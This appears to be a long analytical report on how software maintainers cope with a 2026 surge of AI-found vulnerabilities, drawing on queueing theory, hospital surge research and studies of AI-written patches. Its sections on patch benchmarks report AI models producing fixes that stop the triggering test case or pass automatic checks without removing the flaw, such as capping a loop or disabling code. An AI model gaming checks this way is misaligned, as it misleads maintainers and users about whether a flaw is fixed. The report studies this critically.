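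Software teams reached all three levels in 2026. wolfSSL, with ten engineers on one inbox, was at the conventional level. A company that brings in outside contractors to install fixes is at the contingency level. NIST reached the crisis level when it stopped adding details to whole groups of CVEs, as did curl when it refused all reports for a month. Knowing the levels in advance helps a team decide calmly which standards it would drop first. Kearns and colleagues warn that procedures kept only for disasters tend to fail because nobody is used to them. A software team should therefore practise its emergency release process on ordinary fixes.

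They also distinguish capacity from capability. A hospital with 50 spare beds and no nurses who can treat burns can't take 50 burn patients. A software project with too few qualified reviewers has the same problem. Training can sometimes greatly extend what a few skilled people can do. Kearns and colleagues mention an Israeli exercise in quick training that achieved a ratio of ten to one, apparently meaning ten other nurses for each trained burn nurse.

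*Beyond Resource Expansion* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that extra resources are of little use unless a hospital can fit them into its daily operations and keep them running. In their model, overall performance depended most on the hospital's ability to keep essential services going. The model draws on interviews with 25 experts, so it reflects their beliefs more than what happened in real surges. *A Multisite Investigation of Areas for Improvement in COVID-19 Surge Capacity Management* examined hospitals' practices and found that changes to staffing and to systems were the pair most likely to occur together.

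### Where the comparison fails

Hospital patients eventually recover, move elsewhere or die, so even a badly overwhelmed hospital ends up with empty beds. A software flaw stays until somebody fixes it or retires the software. A hospital can therefore get through a surge by coping until it ends, but a repair team that has coped for 12 weeks still has to clear the whole backlog.

A surgeon also treats one patient at a time, whereas one fix to wolfSSL can protect billions of devices if their owners install it. An extra hour of work is therefore worth far more at a widely used library than at any one company that runs it. Hospitals have no equivalent of a shared library, so their plans give little guidance on where in the software supply chain to add people.

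Finally, unlike the injuries doctors treat, attackers respond to what defenders do. They study published fixes, and if they learn that a software maker puts off certain kinds of flaws, they can look for those.

The surge in AI-found flaws had lasted more than half a year by November. In hospital terms, it is more like a pandemic than a bus crash, which staff can get through by working late for a day or two.

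### What long overload does to staff

People work faster when they see a queue, but the queueing formulas use a fixed service rate, μ. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, measured this speedup at a large US teaching hospital, using about 17,000 trips by the porters who move patients and 2,740 stays in the heart and chest surgery unit. When the porters' load rose by 20%, they made each trip about 3% faster. When the surgery unit's load rose by 10%, patients' stays became about 20% shorter.

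The gain did not last, as overwork slowed both groups down. Kc and Terwiesch defined overwork as how far load had exceeded its normal level over a recent period, four hours for porters and a week for the surgery unit. In the surgery unit, each percentage point of extra load over the preceding week lengthened a patient's stay by about 2%, or six hours.

The unit was normally 78% full. Taken together, the paper's estimates imply that a rise to 88% would at first make stays about 22% shorter. A patient who arrived after a full week at 88% would have a stay only about 2% shorter than normal, because fatigue would have cancelled nearly all of the speedup.

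Ten points of overwork also raised a patient's chance of dying in hospital by about 2%, according to the paper's summary. The calculation behind that figure gives an increase of 2.2 percentage points on an average death rate of 6.8%, so about a third more patients died.

Shorter stays are an imperfect measure of faster work because a full hospital can send people home early, and Kc and Terwiesch found that this did happen. The porters' results don't have that problem, and they show the same pattern on a smaller scale. *Past the Point of Speeding Up* found a similar limit in a group of hospitals. Beyond a certain occupancy, staff could no longer compensate by working harder, and stays lengthened again. The paper estimated that using flexible staff at busy times could have saved those hospitals up to $138 million over 23 months, though this figure was calculated rather than measured in a trial.

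These percentages don't carry over to programmers, but the pattern probably does. Suppose the team that fixes 10 flaws a week pushes itself to 12 for the first four weeks of the 12-week surge, then tires and manages nine a week for the other eight. It fixes 48 + 72 = 120 flaws, the same as at its normal pace. If it continues at nine a week after the surge, with eight new reports arriving each week, it will need 120 weeks to clear the backlog instead of 60. Working harder makes sense for an emergency of a few days, such as a single flaw under attack, but over several months a team needs either more people or less work.

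### Brooks's law

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of a large IBM operating system, wrote that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Experienced staff have to stop and teach the newcomers. Communication also takes more time, because when a team grows from five people to ten, the number of pairs who may need to talk rises from 10 to 45. And some work can't be divided. Brooks called this statement an outrageous simplification, but it became one of the best-known rules in software.

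The evidence supports a weaker version of the claim that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In 1989 Tarek Abdel-Hamid simulated a NASA software project and found that adding people late always made it more expensive but did not always delay it. In 2016 Ingo Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 open-source projects with more than 30,000 developers and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. This doesn't show that total output fell, and the average may have dropped partly because large projects attract many people who contribute only once or twice.

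Whether Brooks's law holds in a surge depends on how long the surge lasts compared with the training. Suppose the team that fixes ten flaws a week has five engineers, who fix two each, and hires two more at the start of the surge. For six weeks the newcomers fix nothing and each takes up half of one experienced engineer's time, so the team fixes only eight flaws a week. After that it fixes 14. By the end of the training, the team is 12 flaws behind where it would have been without the hires, and it needs three weeks at the higher rate to catch up. If the surge ends before those nine weeks are over, hiring will have reduced the number of flaws fixed during it, as the law predicts.

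By the end of the 12 weeks, the larger team has a backlog of 108 instead of 120, which is only a small improvement. But it then clears that backlog in 18 weeks instead of 60. New staff help much more with clearing the backlog than with handling the surge that caused it, so it may be a mistake to cancel a hire on the grounds that the worst will be over by the time the new person is useful.

Repairing flaws is also easier to divide than building a single program. Two people can usually fix two unrelated flaws without talking to each other, and an organisation can have dozens of people install updates, each on a different set of machines. The law should therefore apply most strongly to a small library that few people understand, and least to companies that install other people's fixes.

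### What one flaw cost in hours

Few organisations publish how much work an emergency takes. The best-known figure comes from Log4j, an open-source library that programmers had built into thousands of products to record what the software does. In December 2021 the public learned of a flaw that let attackers take over many of these products by getting them to record a short piece of text. One federal cabinet department told the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from this flaw, according to the board's July 2022 review.

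That is about 200 people in one department working full time for a month. The Apache volunteers who maintained the library released a first fix within about two weeks of the report. The department presumably spent much of that time finding the library, because nobody had a list of all the products that contained it. The extra staff time mostly came from elsewhere in the same organisations, and the board noted that such efforts delayed other important work, including the response to other flaws.

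The hours spent on Log4j are easier to measure than their effect. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through Log4j, and attackers had used the flaw less than many experts predicted. The work may have prevented attacks, or they might not have happened anyway. Log4j is also a poor guide to how much work an average flaw takes. If each of the year's 100,000 CVEs took one department 33,000 hours, that department would need more than 1.5 million full-time staff.

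### Bank of America's contractors

In the second quarter of 2026, Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to help install fixes for flaws that Mythos and other AI models had found. *Bank of America hired 1,000 security consultants to address Mythos-spotted flaws* (Kobie, 2026) reports that they joined about 3,000 existing staff, which increased that workforce by about a third. The contractors were still there in October. *美国银行为修补Mythos发现的漏洞，招募1000名合同工* (CBINEWS, 2026) reports that the bank had feared it could not deal with all the flaws quickly enough by itself, and that it does not expect to need the contractors long term.

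Adding a third more staff can more than double the rate at which a team clears its backlog. If the team that fixes ten flaws a week grew by a third after its surge ended, its spare capacity would rise from two fixes a week to more than five, and it would clear the 120 waiting flaws in less than 23 weeks instead of 60. This assumes that contractors work as well as permanent staff, which is more plausible for installing updates than for repairing unfamiliar code.

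The cost is less clear than some headlines suggest. Slashdot's *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026) says the effort added hundreds of millions of dollars to the bank's third-quarter costs. But the chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said a "couple hundred million plus" covered both software repairs and work on money-laundering rules. Divided among the contractors alone, $200 million would be $200,000 each for three months, so much of it must have gone to other things. The bank's example shows that a rich company can find 1,000 people in a few months, but the bank has not said how many fixes they installed or how much this sped up its patching.

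Temporary staff suit a temporary surge, but people close to the work disagree about whether this one is temporary. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Torvalds saw signs in early November that the flood of AI-prompted patches to Linux had peaked. Days later, Jason Clinton, a security executive at Anthropic, reportedly warned that the real wave was still months away. An extendable contract makes more sense than relying on either forecast.

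### Sharing people between projects

Bank of America could hire 1,000 people to install fixes, while curl's whole security team has seven members. Small projects usually can't afford their own extra staff for a surge, but they could share them.

Queueing theory gives a strong argument for sharing maintainers across projects. Suppose ten projects each have one maintainer who can fix one flaw a week, and each project receives 0.8 reports a week. Under the M/M/1 formula, a flaw takes an average of five weeks from report to fix. If the ten maintainers instead worked as one team on a common queue, the average would fall to about 1.2 weeks with the same staff and workload. With separate queues, one maintainer often sits idle while another has a backlog, whereas a shared queue lets the idle maintainer help.

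The argument assumes that every maintainer can work on every project, which is false for most code. Sharing maintainers also helps much less if all ten projects face a surge at once, because nobody is idle. It should work best for tasks whose skills carry over between projects, such as reproducing a reported flaw, writing an advisory or setting up automatic tests, and when surges reach projects at different times.

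Some open-source projects already share security staff. Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund that Microsoft and Google started in 2022, has paid for security staff at several open-source foundations, including a resident security developer at the Python Software Foundation. Anthropic's six outside firms also act as a shared triage team for hundreds of projects, though not as a shared repair team.

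### Canonical's shorter cycle

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, changed its release schedule instead. In September 2026 it announced that it would release Ubuntu kernel updates every two weeks, according to Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026). Regular updates had followed a four-week cycle since August 2023, according to Ubuntu's *About kernel stable release updates (SRU)*. The change cuts the average wait for the next release from about two weeks to one.

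The new schedule mainly speeds up fixes for less serious flaws, because critical and high-severity fixes already had their own two-week cycle inside the four-week one. Canonical could also start a cycle early. It did so on 3 May for Copy Fail, a flaw that let an ordinary user of a machine take full control of it, according to Ubuntu's *Change in s2026.04.13 Security Cycle Schedule* (2026).

Canonical's history is a reason for caution about short cycles. Before 2023 it used a three-week cycle, but urgent flaws, customer requests and faulty updates disrupted it so often that the team regularly had to extend it. One aim of Ubuntu's four-week cycle was to make releases more predictable. A two-week cycle leaves even less time to absorb such disruptions, and Canonical now has more fixes to include.

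The second part of Canonical's plan, which may matter more, is to offer a safe workaround, where one exists, within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw becoming public and release the full fix later. For Copy Fail, it issued an update that switched off the faulty part of the kernel. A workaround usually takes much less effort than a tested repair, and it gives developers time to do the repair properly. But a workaround that switches off part of the software doesn't work for users who need that part.

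### The cost of haste

A fix that fails comes back as new work. If a share p of fixes fails and returns to the queue, then

useful capacity = μ × (1 − p)

because only the remaining fixes remove a flaw for good. Put another way, each flaw needs an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts. The same holds whether a tired engineer or an AI model wrote the fix. The table applies the formula to the ten-a-week team and its 12-week surge.

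| Fixes attempted each week | Share that fail | Lasting fixes each week | Weeks to clear the backlog after the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 10 | 60 |
| 10 | 10% | 9 | 132 |
| 12 | 10% | 10.8 | 39 |
| 12 | 25% | 9 | 132 |
| 12 | One third | 8 | Never |

Going from ten fixes a week to twelve is a large gain if one fix in ten fails either way. If the team gets the extra speed by skipping tests, and a quarter of its fixes then fail, it would do better to go back to ten careful fixes a week. Teams close to their limit are under the most pressure to hurry, even though they have the least room for mistakes.

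The formula leaves out the harm that a bad fix does before anyone notices. Users may wrongly believe they are safe, or the update may break something that worked. A failure early in the chain also creates work for everyone after it. The first Log4j fix was incomplete, and people by then studying the code closely found further flaws, so Apache released three more versions before the end of December 2021. If 1,000 organisations each needed ten hours to test and install a release, four releases would take them 40,000 hours instead of 10,000.

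Updates can cause outages. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, JPMorgan Chase, the National Security Agency (NSA) and Apple within about a week, and many people suspected that hurried fixes were the cause. Microsoft had fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year before, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that companies' patching was at times causing short-term disruption. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the NSA also linked the outages to patching.

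The details are less convincing. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) reported the explanations for individual outages. The FAA stopped all US flights on 13 November after work to replace copper wires with fibre-optic cable flooded an older system with data. By that account, no security fix was involved. JPMorgan Chase blamed a "software bug", which could have come from a hurried fix or been there for years. Apple blamed an internal update without saying what it was for. The Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outages to "maintenance and technical changes", which covers far more than security fixes. Vasant Dhar, a professor of data science at New York University, complained that "no one has fully explained anything".

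Hurried fixes are therefore a plausible cause of some of these outages, though probably not the FAA's. None of the outages that a company or agency has publicly explained in detail has been shown to result from a hurried fix. Large organisations also have outages in ordinary months, so outages at five well-known ones in one week could be partly coincidence. Comparing the failure rate per update before and after the surge would give better evidence. Even if that rate has not changed, outages may have become more common because organisations are installing more updates.

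*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former security officials see a higher risk of downtime when people fix flaws under pressure without enough care. A common way to plan for this risk is to install an update on a few machines first. If an update breaks one machine in 50 and a company with 10,000 machines tries it on 100 of them for a day, there is an 87% chance that at least one will fail and alert the company before it updates the rest. Even CISA's three-day deadline leaves time for such a trial. But a small trial can miss a failure that appears only when the whole network is busy, and some systems, such as the one that moves a bank's payments, have no spare copy to test on.

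## Using AI to write and check fixes

AI models that find software flaws can also write fixes for them, often in less than an hour. If AI raised repair capacity as much as it raises the arrival rate of reports, the surge would do little damage. Under the M/M/1 formula, a team that receives 8 reports a week and can fix 10 takes half a week on average to resolve each one, including waiting time. If both numbers doubled, the average time would fall to a quarter of a week. But AI would have to speed up every stage of repair, and so far it has sped up writing fixes much more than checking them.

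### The AI Cyber Challenge

From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. For the final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including curl, and seven teams' systems ran unaided for about 143 hours. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semi-final a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The systems submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

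DARPA also gave an average cost of $152 per task, which reporters can easily mistake for the price of a patch. According to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, tasks could also include proving that a flaw existed or correctly judging someone else's report. The teams spent about $359,000 in total, or $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. This overstates the cost of a single patch, because it includes the cost of searching for flaws and of multiple teams patching the same one.

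The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these flaws and 11 patches. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 flaws and 12 patches, so about half had no patch.

Patch quality varied widely. Zhang and colleagues found that 84% of the winning team's patches were correct. The rates for two other teams were 32% and 23%, mostly because they submitted bursts of bad patches for one or two programs. Several systems also broke down partway through, so the totals partly reflect how reliable the systems were.

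### Repair tools in 2026

Companies now use similar tools on their own code. The firms that patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks used a product that runs on Claude Opus 4.7, scans code and proposes fixes. Anthropic did not report how many proposals the firms rejected or how much their engineers rewrote.

Google uses AI to draft fixes for most flaws in Chrome. One agent (a model that can use tools and work through several steps) writes several candidate fixes, another criticises them, and the two repeat the process. Other agents write tests for the fix, which Google says can save weeks of a developer's time, and then a developer reviews the result. Chrome's 1,072 fixes in two versions are good evidence that this works at scale, although Google had also automated triage and could assign its own staff to the review.

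OpenAI's figures are larger but harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), its Codex Security tool had scanned more than 30,000 collections of code since March. People had marked over 70,000 findings as fixed, and software had classed over 500,000 as fixed. A finding need not be serious enough for a CVE, and it can disappear because a developer deleted the code for some other reason. The 70,000 findings marked by people are therefore better evidence of repair, though that count doesn't show how many of the fixes AI wrote.

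In Patch the Planet, OpenAI pays security experts to use its models to find and fix flaws in open-source projects. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that maintainers of the first 19 projects had already accepted 37 changes, some of which were new tests or features. Trail of Bits' public tracker later listed 2,055 issues in 72 collections of code. The experts had written patches for 679 of these issues. Maintainers had accepted 472 of the patches, and the other 207 were still open.

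That left 1,376 issues without a patch, nearly seven times as many as were waiting for a maintainer's decision. Some maintainers may have preferred to write those fixes themselves. If that doesn't explain the backlog, even experts with strong AI models take longer to prepare a patch worth submitting than to find the problem.

### Stopping the test case without removing the flaw

Researchers usually judge an AI-written fix by running the program on a test case, an input known to trigger the flaw. If the program no longer crashes, the fix passes. But a fix can block that input but not others that trigger the same flaw, or it can stop the crash by breaking a feature people use.

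Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from the programming language PHP. Its range() function makes a list of values between two endpoints, and it crashed when given a number and an empty list. One possible fix adds a check just before the code that crashed and reports an error unless both endpoints are text. This stops the crash and passes all of PHP's older tests. But the fix also rejects calls that PHP allows, such as range(9.9, '0'), which combines a number with a number written as text. Installing it could therefore break working programs.

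To detect such mistakes, Le and colleagues collected 112 past bugs from 84 projects, along with the tests the projects' developers added when they fixed each bug. They then had three Claude models write new fixes.

| Model | Stopped the test case | Passed the project's older tests | Passed the developers' new tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
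| Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 fixes that stopped the test case failed the developers' tests. Some of these may be acceptable, since a safe fix can fail a test by handling an error differently from the official fix. The older tests caught very little, and they are often the only ones a project has when a report arrives.

Showing a model the test case can widen the gap between how often its fixes stop that test case and how often they pass the developers' tests. For the 62 bugs in Go programs, Sonnet 4.0's fixes stopped the test case 69% of the time when the model hadn't seen it and 95% when it had. The share that passed the developers' tests rose only from 42% to 48%.

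Human reviewers found a similar failure rate in fixes for the AI Cyber Challenge's planted flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave the flaws to two simpler repair agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One agent's fixes passed every automatic check for 53 flaws, but reviewers rejected its fixes for 20 of them (38%). The other agent's fixes passed for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected its fixes for 26 of them (46%). Some fixes stopped an endless loop by limiting its repetitions, without correcting the mistake that caused it. Another added a command that prevented part of the program from running.

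Running the two agents cost $341. The review took two person-weeks, which at $100 an hour would have cost $8,000, more than 20 times as much.

### The FLAWED study

Researchers at 1Password, which makes a password manager, tested AI on harder repairs in a study called FLAWED, short for "Fix-Like Artifacts with Embedded Defects". 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the study, which covered six flaws, including Copy Fail in Linux and others in Chrome and the mail server Exim. Keith Hoodlet, one of the researchers, explains in Bressers's *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (2026) that they chose severe flaws less than two months old so that the official fixes were unlikely to be in the models' training data. Each complete fix also required changes in several parts of the code.

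OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 each made 540 attempts to fix each flaw, 20 for every combination of nine prompts and three technical setups. The researchers excluded 400 of the 6,480 attempted fixes because the model seemed to have looked up the official fix. The table combines 1Password's results for the remaining 6,080 with the breakdown of failures in TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short*.

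| Result | Share of fixes |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw cleanly | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left a way to exploit the flaw | 49.3% |
| Removed the flaw but added a new one | 2.3% |
| Left the flaw and added a new one | 2.2% |

1Password counts the last three rows, about 54%, as inadequate. During an attack, a company might accept a fix from the second row, because a program that rejects some valid input may be better than one that lets intruders in. More than a third of the fixes in the first two rows were also fragile. When fixing a flaw in Spring AI, for example, both models often filtered certain characters out of users' input when they should have replaced the unsafe component that processed it. An attacker might find another way to reach that component.

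Accurate triage helped AI tools write better fixes. Fixes were clean 31% of the time when the prompt contained carefully checked information about the flaw and how to fix it, compared with 15% when the prompt was wrong about the cause or the fix. A project that rushes triage can therefore also get worse fixes from its AI tools.

The study's grading is open to serious doubt. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile blog post, reports limitations from the full paper. The two models graded the fixes themselves, and their grades agreed with those of human reviewers only 65.9% of the time. The models also missed a bug in 224 of the 248 Copy Fail fixes that contained it. Counting those 224 fixes would raise the share of all fixes that added a problem from 4.5% to about 8%. The Linux developers' own first fix had the same bug, and the study didn't measure how often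 human programmers get such repairs right.

The 26% is therefore a poor estimate of how AI handles ordinary flaws, which are usually easier to fix than these six. 1Password also acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have reduced the models' performance. But Le and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues, who used different flaws and grading methods, also found that at least a third of the fixes that passed basic checks were wrong.

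### When review becomes the bottleneck

Suppose a project has more reports than it can handle. Each week it can triage 25 reports, write 10 fixes, and review and release 12. Writing is the bottleneck, so the project releases 10 fixes a week. If AI triples writing capacity to 30, the project releases only 12 a week, because review and release become the bottleneck.

Even that assumes every fix passes. If half of the AI's fixes fail at review, and a bad fix takes as long to review as a good one, the project releases only 6 good fixes a week, fewer than the 10 it released without AI. By the rework formula, the number of good fixes a week is 12 × (1 − p), where p is the share that fail. If the developers' own fixes all passed, AI helps only when fewer than one in six of its fixes fail.

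The project can avoid this loss if its developers keep writing fixes and reviewers check those first. The 10 human fixes take up 10 of the 12 weekly reviews, leaving two for AI fixes. On average, one of those two passes, so the project gets 11 good fixes a week.

The project could gain more if its developers stopped writing fixes and helped review them. If they review fixes as fast as they used to write them, review capacity rises from 12 to 22 fixes a week. The project then gets 11 good fixes a week if half of the AI's fixes fail, and 16.5 if a quarter fail. The release step would have to keep up, and many projects have few people to move to review. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard on widely used open-source projects, which found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written over 90% of the code added in a year.

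### What would raise the limit

Automated checks can reject bad fixes before a person spends time on them. The table assumes that half of the AI's fixes are bad, that the checks never reject a good one, and that the project can still review and release 12 fixes a week.

| Bad fixes that the checks catch | Share of reviewed fixes that are bad | Good fixes released each week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6 |
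| Half | 33% | 8 |
| 80% | 17% | 10 |
| 90% | 9% | 10.9 |
| All | 0% | 12 |

The checks have to catch 80% of the bad fixes to bring the project back to where it was before AI. Building the program and rerunning its older tests won't catch that many if the results from Le and colleagues are typical. The more accurate teams in the AI Cyber Challenge used stronger checks. They tried each fix against several inputs that triggered the flaw, had a model look for weaknesses in it, or fuzzed the repaired program. One team fuzzed each repaired program for five minutes, and all of its patches were correct, though Zhang and colleagues think that strict filtering and the particular flaws it patched also helped.

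Even strong tests can't confirm that a fix removes the underlying cause. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) notes that confirming this requires first knowing the cause, and that identifying causes automatically is an open research problem. In feedback that 1Password published, Anthropic recommended checking fixes by running the code instead of only reading it, and keeping human experts as the final reviewers for now.

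A mathematical proof can cover every possible input, including those that tests miss. Programmers write a specification, which states precisely what the program must do, and a computer checks a proof that the code satisfies it. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that proving the correctness of seL4, the small core of an operating system, had taken about 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. AI could greatly reduce that work, but people would still have to decide what the specification should contain. If it required only that range() never crash, the fix that rejects valid input would satisfy it. To exclude that fix, the specification would also have to state which inputs range() must accept.

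Finders can also take over some of the maintainers' work by attaching tested fixes to their reports. In July 2026 Google began doing this through its OSS-Fuzz testing service. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory flaw in a C or C++ program, an agent called CodeMender looks for the cause and writes a fix (Kilian and Ingram, 2026, *From Finding to Fixing*). Google then checks that the program builds, that the crash is gone and that the project's tests still pass. CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects during its research phase, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*.

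For now, Google's engineers also review every CodeMender fix before a maintainer sees it, which adds scarce review capacity. But Google describes this review as temporary. If it ends before the automatic checks are good enough, maintainers will have to catch the bad fixes themselves. They can't assume an attached fix is safe, since one that curl received would have created a flaw.

Automatic updates raise the limit at the last stage, installation. Google is developing a way to replace Chrome's background processes one at a time while the browser runs, so that most updates will no longer need a full restart. On Macs, Chrome 150 already restarts itself to install an update if it is running with no windows open. Automatic updates help only with software that can update itself safely, and they also deliver bad fixes to users faster.

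### Where people still have to agree

AI can reproduce a crash or draft a fix without anyone's permission, but maintainers have to agree before a fix goes into their project. They are responsible for the code afterwards, and they know which behaviour their users depend on. Some projects restrict AI-written code, and Kilian and Ingram say Google does not send CodeMender fixes to those projects.

People also have to decide whom to tell about a flaw, because nobody can make it secret again once it is public. OpenAI lets users of Codex Security decide whom to tell, which findings to investigate, and which changes to apply.

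The organisation that runs a system has to agree to the installation, since it knows when the system can safely stop and has to deal with the consequences if an update breaks it. Google offers a version of Chrome called Extended Stable for organisations that have to vet changes first.

People can consent to fixes in advance, so consent doesn't have to create a queue. Someone who leaves automatic updates on agrees once and then receives thousands of fixes. Approving AI-written fixes in advance is harder for maintainers, because a mistake in a shared library can reach every product that uses it. They could start by pre-approving small changes to code with unusually thorough tests, and review everything else individually.

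## Slowing or timing the flow of reports

When maintainers can't raise their capacity quickly enough, the people who find flaws can send fewer reports or time them better. Operations researchers call this admission control, which means regulating what enters a queue and when. A full telephone exchange, for example, gives new callers a busy signal to protect the calls already under way. Some of those callers give up, which permanently reduces the load. But an unreported flaw is still in the software, so limiting reports mostly moves the wait from the maintainers' list to the finder's.

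### The limits in use

Restricting access to a model that finds flaws can reduce the number of reports. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Glasswing partners but not to the public. In May, Anthropic said that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such models. The restriction was meant to keep the model from attackers, but it also limited how many defenders could use it to send maintainers large numbers of reports.

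Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, a security researcher generally confirms each finding before the company reports it, and Anthropic tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it a large batch. Vetting removes only the reports that are wrong, so a maintainer can still receive many valid ones. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying tool rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month of 2026. About three quarters contained something worth looking at, according to comments quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (Willison (2026)), so even perfect vetting would have left Craig-Wood with about 30 reports that month.

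Some projects stopped paying for reports. curl had offered rewards since April 2019 and ended them on 31 January 2026. Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) describes this as an attempt to reduce "terror reporting". curl also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, but decided within a month that this was a mistake and returned to HackerOne on 1 March, still without rewards (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). The worthless reports largely stopped, but the total kept rising, so most of the new finders were evidently not motivated by money. Better AI models arrived in the same months and may explain much of the improvement in quality.

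The Internet Bug Bounty, which used donations to reward people who found flaws in open-source software, stopped taking submissions on 27 March. It had spent 80% of its rewards on finding flaws and 20% on fixing them, and it said it paused partly because the balance between discoveries and repair capacity was changing. Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, had depended on that money since 2016 and had to pause its own rewards, according to Node.js' *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

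curl went furthest and closed its intake altogether. Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) told finders to keep whatever they found from 1 July until the morning of 3 August. Afterwards, in *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg summed up the month as "fine" and called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. At the rate of the spring, a little over one report a day with 15–16% of them confirmed, the closure would have postponed about five real flaws by an average of 16 days. That is a low price for a month's rest, provided that none of the five was serious. Attackers who used one quietly would not have told anyone, so the calm month is only weak evidence that the closure did no harm.

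Disclosure deadlines control timing instead of volume. By convention, the finder publishes the flaw after 90 days even if there is no fix, which gives the maker a reason to fix it. If a fix comes sooner, the finder waits about 45 days more so that users can install it. Grouped release dates, such as Microsoft's Patch Tuesday, similarly control when fixes reach the people who install them.

### Why slow down?

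Reporting more flaws to maintainers who are already at their limit doesn't get flaws fixed any sooner, and the extra reports take time to read. PHP's security team published 15 CVEs between 1 July and 21 October 2026. In the same period it worked through more than 100 reports that turned out to be invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026).

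Each report also gives the details of an unfixed flaw to more people. If each person who knows about a flaw has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 5% with ten people and about 22% with 50. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down wanted more time to design fixes, but waiting to report a flaw also limits how many people know about it. In the meantime, the finder can merge duplicates, test a suggested patch and decide which flaw to report first.

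The usual reply is that the flaw exists whether or not anyone reports it, and attackers with similar models may find it. How much this matters depends on how often outsiders find the same flaws. Suppose that a company withholds 800 confirmed flaws for half a year, and that p is the chance that outsiders find any one of them in a year. Then

expected number found by outsiders = 800 × (1 − (1 − p)<sup>0.5</sup>)

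Outsiders find about 23 of the flaws at 5.7% a year, the rate RAND measured before AI tools, and about 234 at 50% a year. Most outsiders may be honest researchers, but if even one in ten is an attacker, attackers learn of about 23 flaws at the higher rate while the company has told nobody how to fix them.

Nobody knows which rate is more accurate. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve, but gives no number.

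The calculation also has to allow for the flaws maintainers would have left unfixed anyway. Suppose they can fix 300 of the 800 flaws at a steady pace over the half year. The table shows how many of the 800 flaws outsiders can expect to find still unfixed.

| What the company does | If outsiders find 5.7% a year | If outsiders find 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Reports nothing for half a year | 23 | 234 |
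| Reports 300, each just before maintainers can start on it | 19 | 193 |
| Reports all 800 on the first day | 19 | 193 |

The last two rows are the same because maintainers fix the same number of flaws at the same times. Pacing therefore does no harm here as long as maintainers always have the next report when they are ready for it. If the company holds back so many reports that they run out of work, it wastes repair capacity and exposes about 41 more flaws at the higher rate of rediscovery.

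The table leaves out the 400 hours that maintainers would lose by reading 800 reports at once, at half an hour each. It also leaves out what maintainers could learn from the reports. A maintainer who sees all of them may notice that 20 share one cause, or may switch off a risky feature until there is time to repair it.

Pacing reports makes sense when maintainers are at their limit, the finder sends the most dangerous flaws first, and other people are unlikely to find the rest soon. It does harm when maintainers have time to spare, or when the finder withholds a serious flaw that users could avoid with a simple workaround. It is also unwise for flaws that a cheap, widely available model can find.

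### Is an AI-found flaw still a secret?

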